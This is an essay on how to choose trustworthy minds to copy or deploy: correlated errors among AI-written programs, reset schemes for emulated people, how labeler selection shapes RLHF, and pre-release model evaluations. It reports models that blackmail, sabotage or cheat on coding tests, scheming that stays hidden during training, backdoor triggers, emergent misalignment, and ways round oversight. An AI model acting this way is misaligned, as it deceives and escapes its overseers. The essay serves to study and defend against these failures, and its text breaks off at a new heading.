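Experiments with software give some idea of how independent separately made minds might be. In the 1980s, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote a missile-defense program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that these versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

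In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Diversity still greatly reduced failures. On average, single programs failed on 387 cases and groups of three that voted failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

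Voting helped less in a broader study of 224 programming problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to handle. This weakens the case for relying on a second template to catch the first one's rare lapses, which are most likely on unusual inputs.

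Models from different companies may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, even those from different companies. A developer who picks the five best candidates may therefore get five that fail in similar ways. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

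Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model made so many errors that the two would often have been wrong together even if their errors had been independent. Correlation matters more when errors are rarer. If each model had a 1% chance of being wrong, the same drop in correlation would reduce the chance of a joint error from 0.37% to 0.27%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the risk would still be 27 times what it would be with independent errors.

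These studies all measured mistakes, and nobody knows whether bad dispositions are correlated to the same degree. Two models may misread the same ambiguous sentence without sharing any tendency to betray trust. But if the developer selects every template with the same test, the templates may all have a flaw that the test misses. Vetting each template with different methods and assessors would make this less likely. In the polygraph example, a strict cutoff still left about 1,000 candidates, so a developer with a large pool might find five good templates without lowering its standards much.

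## Choosing one person to copy

Nobody has emulated a human being, so nobody has tried any of the proposals for choosing a person to emulate. The proposals are still worth studying because an emulation would allow tests that no employer or security agency can run. Anna Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), argued that emulating people could make it easier to develop powerful AI safely, partly because developers could use existing knowledge of psychology to prepare the selection of candidates in advance. Judging by the record of integrity tests and interviews, that knowledge would rule out some candidates but not identify one safe person. The proposals therefore rely mostly on what developers could do after copying someone.

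### Testing copies and resetting them

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. People work badly when they are tired, distracted or bored, so such a group could get more work out of its computers by saving one emulation at its sharpest, starting a fresh copy for each short job, and deleting that copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under about an hour.

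The same method could produce workers with known loyalties, since every copy starts with the motives of the saved version. A developer could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe their software directly. The copies that went to work would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience had changed their values. Fresh copies of the same saved version would replace them.

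Ordinary vetting uses evidence about other people to support premises 1 and 2, that scores predict misconduct and predict it well enough. Shulman's tests would add evidence about the candidate's own mind. Resetting would support premise 3, that the disposition holds in the conditions the copies will face, but only by preventing value drift. If the template had always been willing to steal when given sole control of an account, every fresh copy would be willing too. If the developer wants to rely on anything it learned about the person before the scan, the plan also needs premise 5, that the copy keeps the original's disposition.

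Resetting makes premise 4, that the remaining error is tolerable when multiplied, harder to satisfy. It protects copies of a good template from drift, but if the template is bad, drift is one of the few ways its copies might improve. A dictator today has to worry about police officers who become disillusioned. Shulman points out that copies of one saved state could staff an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force, with perhaps one copy for every other resident, and that regularly replacing them would stop their outlook from changing. These copies might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but they might also keep a totalitarian government in power forever.

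Willingness to accept deletion could be dangerous too. Shulman imagines a first strike in which the attacker would destroy an enemy but lose 90% of its own population. People who care about their own survival would see this as a disaster, but a group that deletes and replaces its members every day might not.

The paper does suggest one safeguard. Two countries that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different template, could send joint inspection teams to enforce a treaty. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. All messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and regular resets would keep inspectors from carrying secrets home. Because each country would have chosen its own template, the two templates would probably share fewer flaws than templates picked by one developer with one test.

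In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon put more weight on institutions. A developer could test someone repeatedly, restarting them from the beginning each time, and then place the copies in "very careful roles" that make the whole system more predictable than its members. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and called it a dystopian vision. Choosing the right person matters less the more such a system controls its members.

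### A scientist who restarts every hour

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong suggested that a developer find an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein," and run an emulation of that person at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. The developer would reset the emulation to its original state after every hour it experienced. Each version could leave information for the next, but only in a virtual book or library.

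This plan includes no tests on copies, so it depends even more than Shulman's on premises 1 and 2. It also depends on premise 4, since one template would hold enormous power. It adds hourly resets to ordinary vetting. Such resets would have protected the CIA from Aldrich Ames if his values changed during his career, but not if he was flawed from the start.

Values probably change less in an hour than in a thousand years, especially in a thoughtful person in a calm setting. But an hour may be long enough for power to affect behavior. The Swiss business students in the experiments on power became more selfish within about an hour.

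The library is a bigger problem. If the scientist reads a page a minute and each version adds one page, reading takes the whole hour after 60 restarts. At 1,000 times human speed, those restarts take less than four minutes. Versions could summarize earlier notes, but each would then rely on its predecessors' judgment about what to leave out, and small biases could build up from one summary to the next. The developer could allow a week between resets instead of an hour, but that would give each version more time to change as well as more time to work.

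A version might also decide that it dislikes resets and leave its successors a plan for escaping them. The best reply is that every reader of the library is the vetted scientist, fresh from the saved state, so a bad argument has to persuade a good person each time. This is a real protection that an ordinary official, who changes slowly over a career, lacks. But at 1,000 times human speed, the scientist would restart 24,000 times a day, or almost nine million times a year. If one version in a million wrote a persuasive call to rebel, the library would gain about nine of them every year. Because every reader has the same mind, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the next. Human editors could remove such messages, but only if the emulation ran slowly enough for them to keep up.

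### Learning a person by imitation

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes a way to copy a person without first scanning the whole brain. A program would observe someone's actions and learn to predict them, with help from recordings of the person's brain and body. If the recordings were always up to date, the program could simply detect a choice the person had just made, so Wyeth would supply increasingly old recordings as training went on. The program would then have to model how the person reaches decisions. Wyeth also insists on training the program from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that if the attempt failed, the program would probably not be much smarter than a human.

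The argument here relies mostly on premise 5. The proposal also needs a way to ensure that imitation carries over to new situations, which is an unsolved problem. It adds a way to make a copy but no new way to vet one.

Wyeth also has a different kind of trust in mind, since the aim is for the emulation to be loyal to its original. Wyeth expects a typical emulation to care at least a little about its original, and some might serve theirs almost perfectly. That would be good for the original, but an embezzler's loyal copy would be no safer for anyone else. One reader told Wyeth about a charming chief executive who seemed to give other people no moral weight. A faithful copy of him would be dangerous because it would share that indifference.

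Wyeth replied that once developers have tested the technology well, they should emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turned out to be "evil sociopaths," Wyeth argued, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. This is an argument for premise 4. It has the same limits as using several templates, and there is the added danger that one bad emulation might improve itself faster than the rest.

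Drift is a problem for this plan too. Wyeth expects an emulation to diverge from its original unless someone takes steps to prevent it. When a reader said that a fast-running copy would soon have different values, Wyeth answered that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, because people judge their old values by their new ones. For vetting, the reader's argument is stronger, because a developer who approved someone's values at 40 needs to know whether the 40-year-old would have accepted the later ones.

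### Power and the choice of candidates

*3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, objects to relying on emulated people at all. An emulation would have human desires, as Stalin did, but wanting things for oneself is very different from wanting what is good for others. The essay argues that few autocrats have served their citizens well, though it allows that they may be a biased sample. It adds that people would not have invented locks or police if they could trust one another. Even a very moral person might become a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat" if given superhuman abilities. The essay concludes that only a trustworthy AI legal system, smarter than any emulation, could keep emulations honest, so developers would have to solve AI alignment first.

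The argument is strong against giving one emulation unchecked power, as Armstrong's plan would. It is weaker against putting copies to work under ordinary supervision, which is how societies already deal with imperfect people. One reader of the essay suggested that researchers could edit an emulation to make it more trustworthy, but called the idea dystopian. The reader reasoned that researchers would have full access to a type of brain that neuroscientists already know a lot about. Salamon warned in her talk that edited brains could "become inhuman fast." An edited mind would also be a new template that nobody had vetted.

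The replies to Wyeth raise a different worry about candidates, from a critic who was almost certainly Wei Dai. The critic's comments cite two essays as background on "my thinking", and *Human-AI Safety*, an index of posts, lists Dai as the author of both. Dai feared that some emulations might one day do terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies, or waste them. Wyeth answered that developers could select the first few batches for philosophical competence, to avoid locking in a mistake. Dai agreed that this would help but thought many people would oppose it, because the candidates' views would not represent humanity's. Dai's example was that philosophical competence goes along with atheism, so atheists would be greatly overrepresented.

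Even a modest correlation can have a large effect when selection is strict. Suppose half of the population holds some view, and competence correlates at 0.30 with a normally distributed tendency to hold it. Among people as competent as the average member of the top 1 in 1,000, about 86% would hold the view. If only a tenth of the population held it, about 39% of people at that level of competence would.

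Wyeth's own preferences illustrate the problem. Wyeth said that if they were one of the first emulations, they would probably try to upload many rationalists next, who are members of the online community where this discussion took place. Dai would prefer to pause AI development for decades, and considered uploading carefully chosen people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier," partly because power corrupts.

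How much the objection matters depends on the work the copies do. If they only process invoices, they need to be honest, but their religious views hardly matter. Copies that write laws or decide what to do with a galaxy would impose one person's beliefs on everybody, even if they never misused anyone's trust in the narrow sense.

### Whether the copy would be the person who passed

The first emulations may not be good copies. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that they might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that developers had gradually altered to perform better, rather than people selected for stability, loyalty and ethics. A company that waited for better emulations could lose an enormous advantage to one that did not, and a longer wait would make it more likely that someone would use untrustworthy ones.

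If this happened, premise 5 would fail, and vetting the original person would reveal little about the copy. The developer could still test the emulation directly and give the original person the same tests to see where the two differ. But the tests' validity coefficients come from people with intact brains, so they may not apply to the emulation. For example, a calm answer to a question about guilt might come from an honest person with a clear conscience or from an emulation that has lost the ability to feel guilt.

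Shulman proposes using the untrusted emulations, under close human supervision, to help develop faithful ones. Checking for sabotage and escape attempts would slow them down, but Shulman argues that research could still go much faster than with humans alone. Safety would depend on the supervisors at first, and vetting would become important only when faithful emulations exist.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson (2011) doubted that developers could preserve a faithful emulation's values while changing the rest of it. He thought Shulman was picturing values as something like a small computer file, easy to copy and keep the same throughout a large system. In real minds, values may be hard to separate from everything else. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

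Suppose a copy spends two years learning to negotiate and becomes a little more comfortable with bluffing. Resetting it would restore its old values but erase the skill, so to keep the skill the developer would have to vet the copy again. If a developer trained 1,000 versions for different jobs, and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming unsafe during training, there would be a nearly 10% chance that at least one did. Using one version for every job would avoid multiplying the risk in this way, but Hanson points out that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

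Hanson also doubted that sharing values helps much with coordination. Two firefighters can both want to save a building and still run to the same end of the hose. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman described, and more cheaply. An emulation could even agree to the terms of its copies' lives before creating them, including that a copy will be ended when it can no longer pay for its computer. Hanson accepted that copies of the same trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but saw no reason to expect a much greater advantage at larger scales. If he is right, copying one trusted person has fewer benefits than Shulman hoped, but bad copies would also find it harder to conspire.

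### Whether deleting a copy is killing

Readers of Armstrong's proposal disagreed about what its 24,000 daily resets would do to the scientist. One thought they amounted to mass murder. Another compared a reset to removing some of a patient's memories during surgery, since the same mind starts up again straight away. The plan is monstrous on the first view but strange and perhaps acceptable on the second.

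Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of connections such as memories and intentions. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question was only about a person's future self. When a developer deletes one of several copies, the others go on living, but none of them remembers what that copy did after it started. Losing an hour this way might be like forgetting the end of a party, but losing ten years, with the friendships made in them, seems much more like death.

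Some people might accept deletion even if they thought it was death. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on her projects. Every copy would start out willing, but if one changed its mind after a month, the developer would have to delete it against its will or let it continue and risk drift. Storing copies would free the computers for other work just as erasing them would, and the stored copies could potentially be restarted, but this would not satisfy a copy that wanted to keep living now.

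Testing raises moral problems, because a convincing staged situation has to deceive the copy and may frighten it. Salamon thought moral objections might prevent such methods altogether. *3. Uploading* argues that emulations should have human rights and that each original person's copies should share one vote. Another reader of Wyeth's proposal feared that people would abuse emulations on private servers without anyone noticing.

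Mistreatment would also be a safety problem. Wyeth remarks that an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original. A test can only show that a copy is trustworthy under the treatment it received during the test, so a developer who treats copies kindly in testing and then works them without rest has not tested whether they are trustworthy under those conditions.

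### A worked example

Suppose a million people volunteer to become a template and 10,000 of them would accept testing, copying and deletion. The developer gives them the best available human tests, including integrity questionnaires, structured interviews and a full background investigation, and keeps the top ten. If the combined score correlates at 0.40 with trustworthiness and the base rate is 1%, a finalist's risk under the earlier model is about 1 in 33,000. But suppose the 10,000 include one skilled deceiver who can always reach the top ten. A finalist picked at random then has a 1 in 10 chance of being that person.

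The developer picks one finalist at random and, we will assume, makes a faithful emulation. It starts 1,000 copies from the same saved state and gives each a different chance to misuse trust, such as an unguarded account, a bribe or a colleague's private messages. If the deceiver would take 1% of these chances, the probability that all 1,000 copies resist is about 1 in 23,000, as before. If an honest finalist would resist them all, a clean record lowers the risk that the developer picked the deceiver from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 200,000, far lower than any human test could.

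A real person who gave in to one temptation in 1,000 would be unusually honest, but would have only a 37% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row. The developer would probably have to compare how often and how badly the finalists fail, instead of waiting for one who never does.

Testing copies could also answer questions that research on people has left open. The Swiss experiments compared students who had more power with students who had less, whereas a developer could compare the same person with and without power. The developer could let some copies run for a subjective year, test them every week, and use the results to decide how often to reset the others.

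But every copy would remember volunteering, so it would have good reason to suspect a test. An impatient deceiver might misbehave anyway, especially if working copies greatly outnumbered test copies and no copy could tell which kind it was. A patient one could agree on a password with an accomplice before the scan and behave perfectly until somebody used it. The testers would not know the password, so this person's copies would pass every test. If one skilled deceiver in 100 were this careful, a clean record would lower the risk from 1 in 10 to only about 1 in 900, and a million more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it further.

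Observing the software directly, as Shulman suggests, might reveal the password or the plan behind it. But researchers would have to read specific memories and intentions from a simulated brain, which is much harder than running one, because even with a copy of every neuron they would not know which ones held the password.

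## Choosing the people whose behavior trains a model

Nobody can emulate a person yet, but developers already train models on answers that people write and on people's ratings of a model's answers. A developer may hire dozens of people for this work, or far more. The model learns only from their answers and ratings, so the developer has to ask whether these capture a trustworthy person's disposition.

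### How demonstrations and ratings enter training

InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, is an old but unusually well-documented example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often ignored what users wanted. They trained it further in three steps:

1. Contractors, called labelers, wrote the answers they thought a good assistant would give to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
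2. Labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A separate reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and training adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

The reward model gives each answer a score, and training fits the scores to this formula:

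chance that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A gap of 1 point means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A, and a gap of 3 points means 95%. Suppose 40 labelers compare an honest answer with a flattering one, and 39 prefer the honest one. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 39, or about 3.7 points, so step 3 will strongly favor honesty. The one who disagrees has little influence here but could have a lot on a topic that nobody else rates. If most labelers like flattery, step 3 will reward it.

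The labelers' instructions also matter. While producing the training data, InstructGPT's labelers had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An honest labeler who followed the training instructions might therefore have ranked a helpful answer with a small falsehood above a truthful but less helpful one. Her ratings would reflect her employer's priorities more than her own honesty.

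### What developers screen for

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. They checked how often each candidate agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, aiming for at least 75% agreement. They also graded each candidate's answers to delicate prompts, aiming for 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. These criteria cover skill, sensitivity and agreement with the researchers, but not past conduct, such as whether a candidate had stolen from an employer.

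The researchers also hired a comparison group without screening. These labelers agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The two groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about equally often. Screening therefore seems to have made little difference to ordinary preferences, but the comparison could not show whether screening kept out anyone who would have sabotaged the data.

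Later documents disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what five companies had published about six model families up to August 2025. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidate annotators on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and its own guidelines. For an early Anthropic project, researchers chose the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing site and did not filter them by agreement. The documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside platforms hire and manage the workers. Chalkidis found no information on how OpenAI chose annotators for its models from GPT-4 onward, how Google chose them for Gemma, or how Alibaba chose them for Qwen.

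None of the selection criteria that Chalkidis quotes concerns integrity. This is weak evidence about what companies do, because they may run background checks that they don't publish. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers handle the choice of annotators in "strikingly different ways." One decision it lists is whether to drop annotators who give too many unexpected responses. This would remove careless workers, but might also remove an honest person who disagrees with everyone else.

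Integrity tests might reduce cheating by labelers, such as ranking answers at random to finish sooner, but they could not keep every untrustworthy person out of a large group. If each labeler who passes has an independent 1% chance of being untrustworthy, a group of 40 has a 33% chance of including at least one, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to. Each untrustworthy labeler would usually produce only a small share of the data. Under proposals to imitate one chosen person, however, a single mistake in choosing that person would affect everything the model learned.

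### Why imitating people may rule out extinction

Even ordinary demonstrators might be good enough to prevent human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would very likely not cause it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An advanced program should imitate people well, so it would be unlikely to take control and let everyone die.

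Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the program pursuing its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, suggested that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the program that makes these choices would have a goal and might seize the world's resources to make better predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would never have observed its choices affecting anything except the computation around it, so it would have no reason to adopt a more complicated theory in which those choices also affect the outside world.

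David Krueger argued that "achieve this goal as well as possible" can be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would," so a program might learn it instead. Cohen and Hutter answer that a program clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human plans from optimal ones. In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger also suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and that it could be dangerous in between. A developer could reduce this danger by keeping the program away from real tasks until its training is complete, but would need some way to know that it had learned those limits.

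Evan Hubinger and colleagues raise the objection most relevant to vetting. A program with its own goals might imitate people perfectly during training so that nobody corrects it, then pursue those goals afterward. Cohen and Hutter reply that the scheming part would have nothing to do during training except approve the output of the part that imitates people. They write that "a rock could do that," so training would tend to replace the scheming part with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the program is built.

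Their main argument is plausible, but no human has ever controlled the world partly because none has had the opportunity. A perfect imitation of the payroll clerk would be honest only until it had sole control of an account. The claim that few people would accept extinction supports the argument better because it is about dispositions. Avoiding extinction is still a low standard for a template, since someone who meets it could commit ordinary crimes.

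### How later training can undo imitation

The argument also applies only to imitation. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are far more dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. InstructGPT was not a long-term planner, but step 3 of its training already went beyond imitation. If a developer trains a model on the work of honest bookkeepers and then rewards it for every invoice it closes, the model may learn to close invoices that an honest bookkeeper would question.

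Ouyang and colleagues limited such changes by subtracting a penalty when the model's answers moved away from those it gave after step 1. If β is the strength of the penalty, and training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, then:

new probability of an answer is proportional to old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose that after imitation the model gives a certain dishonest answer once in 1,000 tries, and that the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above every other answer. With β = 1, the model will give that answer about once in 370 tries. With β = 0.1, it will do so 96% of the time. A small error in the reward model can therefore almost completely override what the demonstrators taught.

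Some defenders of imitation want the model to imitate how people learn, so that it could keep improving without any other goal. Critics doubt that imitation can capture what a person works out over weeks or months. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to keep learning will have to use another method and check how that method affects the model's honesty.

### Whether good behavior teaches a good disposition

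A labeler writes what she thinks an ideal assistant would say, which may have little to do with how she behaves. For example, a thief can write an excellent answer about why stealing is wrong. The labelers' own honesty is therefore less important than it first appears, but hiring honest people also does not put their honesty into the data.

Records of real conduct also have gaps. The payroll clerk's record would contain no example of how to act with sole control, and neither would the record of a colleague who would have stayed honest. If a model trained on either record were given sole control, its behavior would have to come from something else.

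In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found evidence that models fill such gaps with what they learned earlier from general text. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

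The researchers then trained the model on different kinds of examples and repeated the tests. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 3% |
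| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the examples behind the 15% figure, the AI always resisted the temptation in situations nearly the same as the test, yet the model learned surprisingly little from them. Examples that also gave good reasons worked much better. The advice examples put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI, yet they matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data. They also did better on a broader set of tests, where training on near-copies of the original dilemmas had not helped.

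The demonstrators in this experiment were AI models. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 over the larger Claude Opus 4 to draft the advice examples, partly because Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misconduct. They had in effect vetted the demonstrator, but this mattered far less than improving the recorded answers. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no additional training.

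Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and cannot rule out misconduct in situations they did not test.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for a similar method. Researchers trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, and it behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. It also did not carry over to more realistic tests, where models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies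 used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A method that worked for one model may not work for the next.

### Small flaws that spread

A narrow flaw in the data can also affect behavior that seems unrelated to it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. Afterward, the models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's coding models.

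The effect did not appear when they used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. So the apparent reason for writing the code seems to matter, which fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that reasons can matter more than actions.

A careless but honest programmer could leave the same security holes in her examples as a malicious one, and without any explanation of why the holes are there, the two sets of examples might look identical. The honest programmer would rightly pass an integrity test for demonstrators, but her examples could still do broad damage.

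When the demonstrator is a model, it can pass on its traits through data that has no visible flaws. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. According to Nature Asia (2026), the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Human demonstrators are therefore unlikely to pass on their traits this way, and the risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next.

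Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one of their experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Training and the test both began with the instruction "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." When the researchers left it out of the test, the share was only 12.9%. The effect was weak or absent if the addition was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

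This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the open models tested. It does not establish whether the effect is fragile in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service for customizing models works. Other research suggests that the effect is real and not limited to favorite animals. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a successful replication with one open model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student already had some of this skill, so the training may only have strengthened it.

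### Predicting failures from the data

If flaws in data can spread this widely, it would help to find them before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible. They used more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on particular data would make a particular failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. The questions covered 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and asked each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, 20 times each.

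Leading AI models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did slightly worse than chance.

The researchers' own method did better, with an AUC of 0.80 on new data and on stronger models than any used to develop it. Violence-risk tools typically reach 0.72. In this method, an AI reads the data and rates how strongly the data encourages the failure in question and how broadly it encourages misconduct. A statistical formula then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already shows it.

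Data that passes the forecast would still carry considerable risk. The failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases, and the method was right about 70% of the time on a balanced set. If it is equally accurate for harmful and harmless cases, about 11% of the cases it passes would be harmful, which is about half the original rate. A developer could reduce the risk further by rejecting more data, as with a stricter cutoff on a polygraph.

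Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real collection of chatbot conversations. Their method did best, or tied for best, on multiple-choice tests of all four models they trained. In longer simulated conversations with one model, training on the filtered data increased misconduct by 0.09 points, compared with 0.13 with unfiltered data, but the difference was within the margin of error. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, far fewer than InstructGPT used, and none of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

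### The person, the data or the model

Developers copy the trained model, so they have to base the decision to deploy it mainly on tests of that model. Checking the training data beforehand is still worthwhile because it can reveal flaws while they are easy to fix. If an honest programmer accidentally leaves a security hole in her examples, interviewing her again won't reveal it, but a security scan of her code might find it before a model learns from it.

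Vetting makes the most sense as a defense against deliberate sabotage. A skilled saboteur could write examples that look harmless to a reviewer but teach the model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. Testers would be as unlikely to guess that phrase as the deceiver's password in the emulation example. A background check might not catch the saboteur either, but it uses evidence that the other methods lack. Having several people cover each topic independently would also help, because no single labeler could decide what the model learns about it.

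Thoroughly vetting thousands of labelers would be expensive, and most of them have little individual influence. The people who write their instructions have much more. At OpenAI in 2022, a small group of researchers decided to put helpfulness first, and they chose labelers who tended to agree with them. At Anthropic, the constitution guided the rewriting that made the advice examples effective. A developer with a limited budget for background checks should probably spend most of it on the people who write such documents, or who can change the reward model or training data without anyone else's approval.

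## Choosing which model checkpoint to deploy

A developer that has just trained a model usually chooses between releasing the new checkpoint and keeping the one already in use. It doesn't have a million volunteers to choose from, and it has no base rate for a new kind of checkpoint. But unlike an employer or a security agency, it can see how the candidate handles hundreds of thousands of real requests before anyone relies on the answers.

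### The checks before release

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing, deliberate underperformance, alignment, and monitoring after launch. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in such a report in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Most of these checks have a rough equivalent in how we vet people.

A fixed test set is like an integrity questionnaire. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, and a program or another model grades the answers. But researchers know roughly how well integrity questionnaires predict conduct because they have followed thousands of people who took them. Each checkpoint is a single test-taker, so a developer has only a few earlier releases from which to judge whether its tests predicted conduct.

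Staged temptations are like the answer keys that Hartshorne and May gave to schoolchildren. For example, a developer may set a coding problem that has no honest solution and see whether the model cheats. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, they cheated on 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) says that still newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly cheat far less on complex tasks. The children thought nobody could find out what they did, but a model may recognize the setup as a test.

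In an automated audit, one AI model talks to the candidate model at length and adapts its questions to the answers, for example by following up on an evasive reply. Another model then grades the transcript. The auditor and the candidate may come from the same company and share blind spots, whereas human interviewers and job applicants rarely have the same upbringing.

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal states. This is a bit like a polygraph test, in that it doesn't rely on what the candidate chooses to say. Researchers can read every number in a model exactly, while a polygraph picks up only a few bodily signals, but it is hard to work out what the model's numbers mean.

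Outside evaluators do a job like that of background investigators. An investigator can talk to people who have known a candidate for twenty years, but a new checkpoint has no such history, and outside evaluators can examine only what the developer lets them see.

Some tests measure ability instead of disposition. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, describes tests of whether a model understands its situation and can reason its way around oversight. A model that fails them very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its disposition. This argument no longer applies once models can pass the tests, and it assumes that the model did not fail on purpose.

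### OpenAI's forecasts of its own releases

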